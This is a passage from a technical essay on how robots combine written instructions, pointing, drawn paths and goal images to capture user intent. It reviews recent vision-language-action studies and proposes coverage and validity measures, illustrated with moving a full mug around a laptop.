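Suppose two identical coasters are on the desk. The user taps one of them on the camera image, draws a line to it that curves round the laptop, and types: "Put the mug here. It's full, so keep it level. Don't carry it over the laptop, because a spill would ruin it. Leave the vase alone. The pen can go anywhere." The user needs all three inputs because only the tap identifies the coaster, only the line gives the route, and only the words explain why the route bends.

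The parts also clear up each other's ambiguities. The written ban rules out reading the flat line as a route over the laptop. The written reason helps if the desk changes. If somebody removes the laptop, the robot can ignore the bend in the line, and if a tablet now lies in the way, the same reason applies to it.

If a robot respects every part, the outcomes it may produce are those that fit the words $w$, the point $p$ and the line $l$ all at once:

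$$A(w, p, l) = A(w) \cap A(p) \cap A(l) .$$

Each new part can only make this set smaller, which helps when the goal is under-specified but not when it is over-specified. If the line passes 30 cm from the laptop and the robot has to follow it exactly, adding words won't allow a path at 20 cm unless they are about the line itself, such as "the line is only a rough guide". Similarly, "the pen can go anywhere" cancels part of a goal image. If two parts contradict each other, the set is empty and the robot has to disregard something.

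### How much an extra part helps

VIMA and MUTEX, both from 2023, are early examples. VIMA accepted sentences in which pictures of objects replaced some of the words, and MUTEX trained a single policy on tasks described in several formats. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* cites MUTEX's success rates in simulation as 50.1% with text, 61.6% with a goal image, and 59.2% with both. The combination did better than text alone but slightly worse than the goal image alone.

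The same paper tested another policy with text alone and with text plus a generated goal image. The image raised success on single steps from 59.0% to 73.1%, and on chains of five steps from 0.2% to 30.9%. If the steps were independent, the single-step rates would give about 7% and 21% for five steps, so the image helped more on long chains than those rates would predict. This test didn't include images without text.

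A user's mark on an image can supply information that the words lack. In *Guide, Think, Act*, Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026) present GTA-VLA, which takes a written instruction and, optionally, a point, box or line on the camera image. They tested it in simulation on unfamiliar objects and on scenes with several objects of the same kind.

| Input | Unfamiliar objects | Several similar objects |
|---|---|---|
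| Detailed instruction | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Instruction and point | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| Instruction and box | 56.9% | 43.7% |

The two-coaster problem most resembles the scenes with identical objects in different places, where a point raised success from 29.2% to 50.0%. A box helped less there, possibly because it can include part of a neighbouring object. The simulator supplied the marks, so a user who places them less accurately might gain less.

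Adding a line raised success only from 27.8% to 30.5% on tasks with obstacles or a restricted path. But these lines ran straight from the gripper to the target and didn't show a way around anything, so we can't infer much from this result about how well a drawn detour would work.

### Training one policy on many kinds of prompt

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model with an unusually varied prompt. Besides the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", the prompt can include the parts listed in this table.

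| Part | What it contains | How often training included it | Who supplies it in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask text | The next step, such as "open the fridge door" | 70% of examples with subgoal images | A language model or a person |
| Subgoal images | Up to three camera views of the near future | 25% of examples | An image generator |
| Speed | Length of the whole run, rounded to 500 time steps | About 81% of examples | Software, by a fixed rule |
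| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | About 81% | Software, always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot makes an error in this segment | About 81% | Software, always "false" |
| Control mode | Joint or gripper commands | Always | Chosen for the task |

Training randomly dropped all three labels together 15% of the time and otherwise dropped each one with a probability of 5%, so each label remained in $0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 81\%$ of examples. Because the policy was trained on many incomplete prompts, it can work with whichever labels are available.

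Subgoal images are rarer in training because they make the task too easy. Given a picture of the scene a few seconds later, the policy only has to infer the movement between two frames. A policy that always had such a picture would probably perform badly without one. Training also included generated images, so that the policy would learn to handle their flaws.

Unlike a picture of the finished scene, subgoal images can show part of how to do a task. The instruction "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture from the wrist camera can show the grip. A series of such pictures could also show the mug moving around the laptop.

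The labels let the researchers train on failures and clumsy runs without teaching the robot to imitate them. They tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts, training on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their recordings and then on all of them. With labels, the policy kept improving as they added worse recordings, but without labels, more data could make it worse. Removing the labels also lowered performance on espresso making, box building and laundry, with the largest effect on successes per hour.

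The benefit of subgoal images varied more. They helped with roundabout instructions such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and with folding laundry on a type of arm that had no laundry recordings. They were critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because its training had only shown food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. They made little difference on short new tasks such as spinning a desk fan.

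These images contain no extra information from the user, because the generator makes them from the subtask text, the camera views and the labels. The gain presumably comes from what the generator learned from web images and videos, which helps it turn unusual words into a concrete scene.

### A different format for each step

A user may not need every format at once. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained a policy to accept six styles of command: whole tasks, subtasks, simple motions such as "move left", gripper paths, points, and combinations of these. Paths and points are written in the prompt as pixel coordinates. Software expanded about 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands, and the policy trained on one randomly chosen command for each frame.

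The robot succeeded in nearly every trial when a person steered it and could use any style. Points and paths worked best for objects whose names the policy hadn't learned, and motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations. Task and subtask commands were never the best, but they were reliable for familiar steps. A person could therefore point at an unusual coaster and then write "put the mug down".

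A VLM can make these choices too. With Gemini 3.0 issuing the commands, the robot completed 84% of the steps in multi-step tasks, compared with 64% when the VLM could only use subtask text. In one case, the robot kept reaching for a vegetable when told to get a hammer, and the VLM corrected it by telling it to move right and up. The researchers didn't let the VLM issue gripper paths because it was bad at drawing them, so for now the user would have to draw the detour.

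Even a simple motion command can be ambiguous. If the robot is told to "move left" while holding an object, it tends to look for somewhere on the left to put the object down. A user who meant only to start the detour might find that the robot has put the mug on a notebook.

### A plan the user can correct

Combining formats also lets the robot show what it is about to do. In *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026), the user gives a written task and the model draws its plan for the next subtask on the camera image. Boxes mark objects, points mark places to touch or aim for, and arrows show movement. Some arrows show rotation about an axis, which a plain line tracing the gripper's path leaves out. The part of the model that produces the movements then takes the drawing as an input.

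Without the drawing, the policy's success rate at stacking three simulated blocks fell from 34.5% to 9.8%. But the drawings also accounted for 61% of all failures.

In a further test, a person could pause the robot and edit the drawing before it moved. This raised the share of completed subtasks from 52.0% to 75.0% for tidying a table, from 27.6% to 44.0% for pouring tea, and from 67.0% to 85.5% for picking and placing. More than half of the tea-pouring subtasks still failed, so many of the errors must come from something other than the drawing, perhaps the robot's movements.

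In the mug example, the user could notice an arrow that crosses the laptop. But the drawing has no symbol for "never go here", so the user would have to check each new drawing.

### Drawings and muscle signals with few words

*AnyUser* lets the user photograph a room, draw on the photograph, and optionally add a remark such as "vacuum under the table but not the rug". The system cuts each drawn line into segments and compares each segment with the parts of the photograph to find what it refers to. It then combines the result with a summary of any remark and picks one of seven actions: go forward, one of four turns, check under something, or cover an area.

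The 32 participants in a study completed between 85.7% and 96.4% of tasks. Among those aged 65 and over, 92% specified a cleaning task within three attempts, compared with 48% using a tablet interface with menus. The small set of actions probably improves reliability, but turns of 45° and 90° are too coarse for steering a mug between a laptop and a vase. The system also condenses the whole remark into one list of numbers and uses it for every segment, so a ban on one small area could easily be lost.

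*Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (2025) also combines drawings with optional text. The text can state constraints, and the user can write it by hand on the image. For example, a user could write "not over this" beside the laptop.

Staley and colleagues, whose coloured markers helped most in cluttered kitchens, also tested electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles. Three people used wrist gestures to steer a robot arm left or right and to select one of four identical blocks. The written instruction was the same for every block. On a clear table, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials with either EMG or a full written description. With clutter, it succeeded in 50% of trials with EMG and 30% with the description.

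That comparison favours EMG, because EMG users could watch and correct the robot throughout, while the written description was fixed at the start. A fairer comparison would let people give new written commands during the run.

### When words and images disagree

Several research groups have tested what happens when the instruction conflicts with what the camera shows. *LA4VLA* tests a policy trained in the usual way on short movements, each in a single direction. With the matching camera image, the predicted movement followed the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. With no image, this fell to 63%. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it fell to 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the image pulled the policy the wrong way.

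One reason is that the scene often makes the task clear, so policies can do it without the words, as some can without a demonstration video. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of simulated kitchen trials, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. *LA4VLA* adds that a recording can contain thousands of images but usually has only one instruction.

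*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) supports this explanation. It swapped the instructions in two groups of simulated tasks. The policy followed the new instruction when one scene allowed ten different tasks, but ignored it when the starting layout predicted the task. When the instructions were unreadable, a policy trained on all the tasks still succeeded in 82% to 86% of trials in the group where the layout predicted the task, but in only 10% of trials in the other group.

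The problem also affects newer policies. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four and found that they mostly went for the original object even when the instruction was changed to name another object in the scene. *VLA-Trace* (2026) also found that editing instructions had a limited effect. In *DeRail* (2026), replacing the camera images with a blank one cut average success to 1.9% or less for every policy, but several policies still completed many tasks without their original instructions.

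Better training can weaken this bias. The robot in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) put a cup in a shoebox when told to, although a shoe was next to it. When the command changed partway through a movement, the robot briefly continued towards the old target and then turned to the new one. Ai and colleagues also got their robot to put rubbish in the box for dishes and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what its training data showed.

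In all these tests, the image shows the current scene. A different problem arises when two parts of the user's own prompt conflict, such as a tap on the left coaster and the words "the right coaster". Lee and colleagues' experiment with MolmoAct comes close to testing this, but the original instruction didn't say which bowl to pick up, so the drawn line added a detail without contradicting the words. In a stricter test, the instruction would name one bowl and the line would lead to the other.

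### Why systems rarely rank the parts

The parts of a prompt seldom contradict each other in training data, because software usually derives them all from the same recording. The path, the future image and the description then all match what the robot did, so the policy can rely on any of them.

A simple model shows the consequence. Suppose the words call for a sideways movement $x_w$, the picture calls for $x_g$, and the policy predicts

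$$a = k\,x_w + (1 - k)\,x_g .$$

If $x_w$ and $x_g$ are equal in every training example, every value of $k$ fits the data equally well. Training might end with $k = 0.2$ by accident, and nobody would notice until the words and the picture disagreed. If the words specify 10 cm to the left and the picture specifies 10 cm to the right, the robot moves 6 cm to the right. Dropping parts of the goal at random during training teaches a policy to act on each part alone, but not what to do when two parts conflict.

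Designers could add contradictory prompts to the training data and label the correct response, but they would first have to decide what is correct. No single order of priority among the inputs works in every case. The line should usually determine the route and the tap should determine the coaster, but a written ban on crossing the laptop should override a line that crosses it. If the tap and the words indicate different coasters, the robot should ask which one the user means.

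Some methods do give designers a way to favour one part. RoboPrompt favours the user's drawing at first and then lets its influence fade. $\pi_{0.7}$ can use classifier-free guidance, which compares the plan with and without a chosen part of the prompt. If $v$ is the change that a denoising step would make to the plan with the full prompt, and $v_0$ the change without that part, the robot uses

$$v + \beta\,(v - v_0) .$$

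A larger $\beta$ amplifies whatever that part contributes. Ai and colleagues used this only for the speed, quality and mistake labels, but it could also strengthen a written ban. Even then, the robot could still violate the ban.

### Parts the user never chose

A user of $\pi_{0.7}$ may write only the task and leave the rest of the prompt to software. Under the speed rule, the target is then a run shorter than about 85% of the recorded runs of that task. That speed is sensible for folding laundry but risky for moving a full mug. A quality score of 5 reflects what the people who labelled the recordings thought was good, and their criteria may not include keeping coffee away from laptops.

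The generated pictures are a more serious problem, because they can contradict the user's instruction even when that instruction is consistent. Suppose the user includes the ban on crossing the laptop in the task, and the language model writes the next step as "carry the mug to the coaster". The image generator receives that step but not the task, so it may produce a picture of the mug above the laptop. The policy then gets the user's ban in words along with a picture that violates it.

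*Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) avoids this loss by giving the user's full instruction to both the image generator and the policy at every stage. The generator therefore receives the ban, although it could still misinterpret it.

General image editors fill in details that the words left open, such as the direction of the mug's handle. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* shows that they sometimes also change things the instruction didn't mention or add new objects. The paper's own model is trained with a penalty for changes outside the moved object's old and new positions, which should keep the vase in place. When such a model works through several steps, it starts each picture from the previous one, so a vase that shifts slightly in the first picture stays shifted in all the later ones.

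Recording who supplied each part of the prompt would help the robot distinguish the user's wishes from generation errors. If the user's picture shows the vase in a new place, the user may want it moved there, but if a generated picture shows the same thing, the robot should treat it as a mistake and generate another. A VLM could also check every generated picture against the user's written prohibitions before the policy receives it, though it would miss a violation that happens between two pictures.

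## How can one measure how much of a user's intent a format carries?

Counting outcomes makes it possible to measure how over-specified or under-specified a goal is. Let $I$ be the set of outcomes the user accepts and $A$ the set that fits the specification. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap I|}{|I|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|A \cap I|}{|A|} .$$

An over-specified goal has coverage below 100%, and an under-specified one has validity below 100%. Low coverage is usually less dangerous than low validity, because having fewer acceptable options matters only when something blocks the remaining ones or makes them hard to achieve.

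### Counting end states

Suppose the desk has 60 cells, one of which holds the coaster, and the mug's handle can point in eight directions. That makes $60 \times 8 = 480$ end states, and the user accepts the eight in which the mug is on the coaster. A specification that admits $|A|$ end states carries $\log_2(480/|A|)$ bits of information, since each bit halves the number of possibilities.

| Specification | Admits | Acceptable | Information | Coverage | Validity |
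|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image, mug on coaster | 1 | 1 | 8.9 bits | 12.5% | 100% |
| on(mug, coaster) | 8 | 8 | 5.9 bits | 100% | 100% |
| "Right half of the table" | 240 | 8 | 1 bit | 100% | 3.3% |
| Goal image, mug one cell too far left | 1 | 0 | 8.9 bits | 0% | 0% |

The correct goal image carries three bits more than on(mug, coaster) because it also specifies the direction of the handle, which rules out seven of the eight acceptable outcomes. The photograph with the misplaced mug contains the same amount of information but doesn't convey any of the user's intent.

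Mehta and colleagues measure information of another kind, the share that a flat drawing loses:

$$I_{\text{loss}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(z)} ,$$

where $z$ is the gripper's position along the camera's line of sight and $x$ and $y$ are its positions across the image. Suppose the gripper's positions have a standard deviation of 20 cm from left to right, 15 cm from front to back and 10 cm in height. A camera looking straight down loses the height, which is $100/725$ or 14% of the variation. One looking across the desk from the front loses 31%. But if the user mainly cares whether the mug clears a 10 cm box, the 14% contains everything that matters.

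Coverage and validity also depend on which objects the evaluation counts. If it adds the pen, which can lie in any of the other 59 cells, the user accepts $8 \times 59 = 472$ outcomes, and the goal image still covers only one. If it instead adds the vase, which has to stay where it is, on(mug, coaster) admits 472 outcomes, of which only eight are acceptable, so its validity falls from 100% to 1.7%. An evaluation will therefore favour relations if it varies only the pen and photographs if it varies only the vase.

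Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which is wrong for a trained robot. A policy that has learned to put mugs on coasters would do much better than 3.3% with "right half of the table", but the improvement would come from its training.

### Counting ways of getting there

The same method works for how the robot reaches the goal. Suppose the mug can pass in front of the laptop, behind it or over it, and can stay level or tilt. Of these six combinations, the user accepts two, a level mug passing in front and a level mug passing behind.

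| Specification | Admits | Acceptable | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any format that shows only the end state | 6 | 2 | 100% | 33% |
| Line drawn in front of the laptop | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| "Not over the laptop" | 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| "Not over the laptop, and keep it level" | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Video of a level mug going in front, copied exactly | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

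These figures assume that the robot follows the instruction, which has to be measured separately, for example by the pass rate. Words do best here because the user wants to forbid something that can be stated briefly. If the user wanted the mug to follow a particular curve between six objects, the path could be drawn in one stroke but would take a long paragraph to describe.

Combining the 480 ends with the 6 means gives $480 \times 6 = 2{,}880$ possible outcomes, of which the user accepts $8 \times 2 = 16$. A goal image admits six outcomes, two of them acceptable, so its coverage is 12.5% (2 of 16) and its validity is 33% (2 of 6). A line that runs in front of the laptop to the coaster, but does not constrain the handle, admits 16 outcomes, eight of them acceptable, so its coverage and validity are both 50%. The line scores higher on both measures even though it carries fewer bits than the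 goal image (7.5 versus 8.9).

### What else could the user have given?

Both shares take a specification literally. But if a user asks for "the right half of the table" with a coaster in plain view, the robot can also learn something from the fact that they didn't mention the coaster. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat whatever a person gives a robot as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ turns each option into robot behaviour. An instruction, for example, stands for all the paths that fit it, each equally likely. If $r(\xi)$ is how much the user likes a path $\xi$, they choose option $c$ with probability

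$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)} ,$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick the best option. The robot uses this to reason backwards from the choice to what the user likes. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would comply, but a user who wanted it to stay still would have told it to.

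If acceptable outcomes score 1 and all others 0, the expected score of an instruction equals its validity, so the formula applies directly to the mug. Suppose $\beta = 5$, and the user either wants the mug on the coaster or would accept it anywhere in the right half. If the user could also have said "on the coaster", the first kind of user would say "the right half" only 0.8% of the time, and the second kind 50% of the time. Those words are then 63 times as likely to come from someone who would accept anywhere in the right half. If the interface offers only "left half" and "right half", the probabilities are 54% and 99%, and the ratio falls to 1.8, so the same words are much weaker evidence that the user would accept anywhere in the right half.

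A photograph doesn't reveal whether the user cares which way the handle points, because the handle has to point somewhere. An "any direction" button would help if users who don't care pressed it. But the formula gives them no reason to, because it rewards only validity, not coverage, and the button and the photograph both have a validity of 100%.

The choice of format can be informative too. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every correction still led through lava, switching off was the sensible choice, and a robot that considered the corrections the person had not used learned more about how bad lava was. By the same reasoning, a user who draws a line when they could have typed "put the mug on the coaster" probably cares about the route. But some users may simply prefer drawing. When the simulated person chose a format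 at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate drew much worse conclusions.

A robot can also misjudge which options the user had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy wrapping and high prices. In the paper's simulations, such mistakes usually didn't change the robot's behaviour, but the worst ones led it to infer the opposite of the truth. An app with a brush for marking forbidden areas could cause this error. If the user never found the brush, the robot would treat the unmarked laptop as something it was allowed to cross.

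### What people put in and leave out

*Distill* defines a user's true intent as a specification that contains everything necessary (sufficient) and nothing more (minimal). Roughly, a sufficient specification has full validity and a minimal one has full coverage. Users first describe the task freely and then assemble a list of steps. A program deletes steps that later ones imply, such as picking up ibuprofen before delivering it to a doctor, but users can restore them. For each remaining step, users choose between the action and its result. They then mark which steps can happen in any order.

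Sixty-one people tried this online, with a simulated hospital and no real robot. About half had to specify two results (a patient with ibuprofen and a doctor with an X-ray file), and the others invented their own tasks. In the first group, 77% over-specified the means in ordinary sentences by using words such as "then" or "after", although the researchers had set no order.

For the 21 people in that group whose steps achieved both results, the lists shrank from 9.5 steps to 3.9 on average. The lists for people's own tasks shrank from 5.9 to 3.2. The researchers then moved objects around the hospital and had a planner follow each version. This comes close to testing coverage, because a needless step, such as going to a room the doctor has left, forces a detour. In the group with set results, plans took 25.1 actions with the original lists and 17.8 with the final ones. Most of this reduction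 came from deleting implied steps.

A shorter list can still leave out something the user wants. Among people with their own tasks, 40% restored at least one step that the program had deleted. One participant cared more about the procedure than the result, and another wanted the patient's medicine to arrive before any files. The method also did little for people who had left something out themselves. In the group with set results, seven of 28 people failed to specify both, and reviewing the program's version didn't change that.

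Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression*, call the findings from this study preliminary and plan to test the approach on a robot with spoken instructions. They also note that people rarely used words such as "if". A user who would let the mug pass over a closed laptop may therefore never mention that exception, and the robot would then rule out an acceptable route.

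Drawings leave out different parts of a user's intent. In *Sketch Interface for Teleoperation of Mobile Manipulator* (2025), Iwanaga, Tsuchinaga and colleagues gave 33 people 30 seconds per task to draw instructions for a one-armed robot on a picture from its camera. There were 27 tasks, and nobody saw a sample drawing.

- For grasping, 71% of drawings used a C-shape like the robot's gripper, which shows where to hold an object and from what angle.
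- For driving to a place, 86% used a line or arrow for the path.
- For putting, throwing or handing over an object, about half circled the destination. Only about 5% showed the object in its new place.
- For pulling a drawer out about 10 cm, 27% of people wrote "10 cm", and more than half gave no distance.
- For stacking three cups, 42% wrote down the order.

When people can draw whatever they like, they mostly draw actions and destinations, whereas a policy like RT-Sketch needs a drawing of the result. The participants had just seen a picture of the robot doing each task, which may have led them to draw actions more often. An arrow on a drawer with no distance marked has full coverage but low validity, because it also allows pulling the drawer all the way out.

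*SketchDynamics* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied sketched motion in animation with 24 people in three stages. A VLM turned their storyboards into short videos. An arrow could mean movement, rotation or "look here". The model tended to keep the meaning and tidy up the geometry, so it smoothed one person's wobbly wave but did not follow an exact angle that another had drawn. A robot that tidied a sketched detour around the laptop in this way might pass over the laptop.

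In the second stage, the system asked 87 questions about ambiguous marks over 24 attempts, and participants judged 19 of the results closer to what they had in mind. In the third stage, participants could correct the finished video. They drew 36 of 55 corrections, usually to change paths, sizes or directions, and typed the rest, usually to change timing or repetition. Li and colleagues also observed that people often began without a complete idea and developed it as they worked. This makes coverage and validity harder to measure, because $I$ may change while the user is drawing.

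Mahadevan and colleagues compared edited pictures with typed instructions by checking both against a correct list of steps, so no robot's skill affected the scores. People left out 1.3 steps per task with pictures and 2.0 with text. Total errors were similar, at 2.3 and 2.6, but people rated their confidence that a robot would interpret them correctly at 6.4 out of 7 with pictures and 4.7 with text, so confidence is a poor substitute for measuring errors. The researchers call the comparison a best case for pictures and a worst case for text, because people had to type every step, including many that a language model could have filled in.

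Good instructions can also lose their meaning when a model turns them into robot code. In a separate test, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote code from the pictures. When the pictures showed an orange going into a bowl for washing, the code did this correctly in eight of ten attempts, but in six it also moved a second orange that should have stayed in place. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes with the same pictures.

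### Why success rates don't settle the matter

A robot trial tests the format, the user, the training data and the policy's skill together, so a format that carries less intent can have a higher success rate. Suppose users specify their intent correctly 90% of the time with one format and 60% with another. If the first format's policy completes 50% of the correctly specified tasks and the second's completes 80%, the success rates are 45% and 48%.

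Training can also make a format look better than it is. Xiang and colleagues' policy, for example, hardly needed the demonstration video to put bread in a basket. A policy trained on 80,000 examples of one format and 500 of another will probably work better with the first, regardless of which is easier for people to use.

The user's effort also complicates the measurement. In RT-Trajectory, the researchers practised their drawings beforehand. Mehta and colleagues' participants took about half as long to make drawings as to give physical demonstrations, so an experimenter comparing the two can equalise the time or the number of examples, but not both.

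A second experiment by Iwanaga and colleagues shows how weak software can make a format look worse than it is. Ten people had a real robot grasp five objects, both by sketching and by pressing buttons that moved its joints. They rated sketching as less work, but the buttons were slightly faster and more successful on average. With a disc and a power adapter, people spent about half of the sketching time adjusting the grasp that the software had computed from their drawing, so better software could reverse the result even if the drawings stayed the same.

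Human raters can assess some parts of a user's intent separately, as when RT-Sketch's raters judged the task and the arrangement separately. But they still judge what the robot did rather than what the user conveyed.

### An experiment that would separate them

None of these studies measures coverage and validity directly. Researchers could do so with the mug job in four steps:

1. **Find $I$.** Each user watches short simulated clips of the job, with different end states and routes, and accepts or rejects each one.
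2. **Collect specifications.** The user specifies the job in every format, in random order, with the same time limit and no rehearsal.
3. **Find $A$.** Other people, who haven't seen the user's answers, receive one specification each and mark the clips that fit it. This gives coverage and validity without a robot.
4. **Add the robot.** One policy, trained on the same recordings with labels in every format, carries out the specifications. The researchers score completion separately from fidelity to the instruction, as *AnyUser* does.

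The fourth step needs three controls. The first is a run with a blank specification, which shows what the policy does by default. The second is a run with a specification that the researchers wrote from the user's accepted clips, which shows how well the policy can do in that format. The gap between this run and the one with the user's own specification shows how much performance is lost when the format is used in practice. In the third, a person steers the arm remotely using only the user's specification. If that person succeeds where the policy fails, the specification was good enough and the policy caused the failure.

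The choice of clips matters because acceptable outcomes are rare. With 480 end states, 40 random clips would include fewer than one acceptable outcome on average. The researchers could instead show all eight acceptable end states and a random 40 of the other 472. Suppose people given a drawing mark all eight as fitting, along with four of the 40. Two thirds of the marked clips are acceptable, but those four represent about 47 end states, so the validity is only

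$$\frac{8}{8 + 47} \approx 15\% .$$

The users should judge the clips again at the end, in case specifying the job changed what they wanted. The researchers should also report serious failures separately, because a simple count gives a broken vase the same weight as a mug slightly off its coaster.

In half of the robot trials, the experimenter should change the desk after the user has finished specifying the goal, then give the user new clips to judge. On an unchanged desk, a goal image with 12.5% coverage can succeed every time, because the robot needs only one acceptable outcome. But suppose someone then puts a box in front of the laptop. If the user drew a line there, the robot has no acceptable route left, whereas if the user wrote "not over the laptop, and keep it level", it can still take the route behind the laptop.
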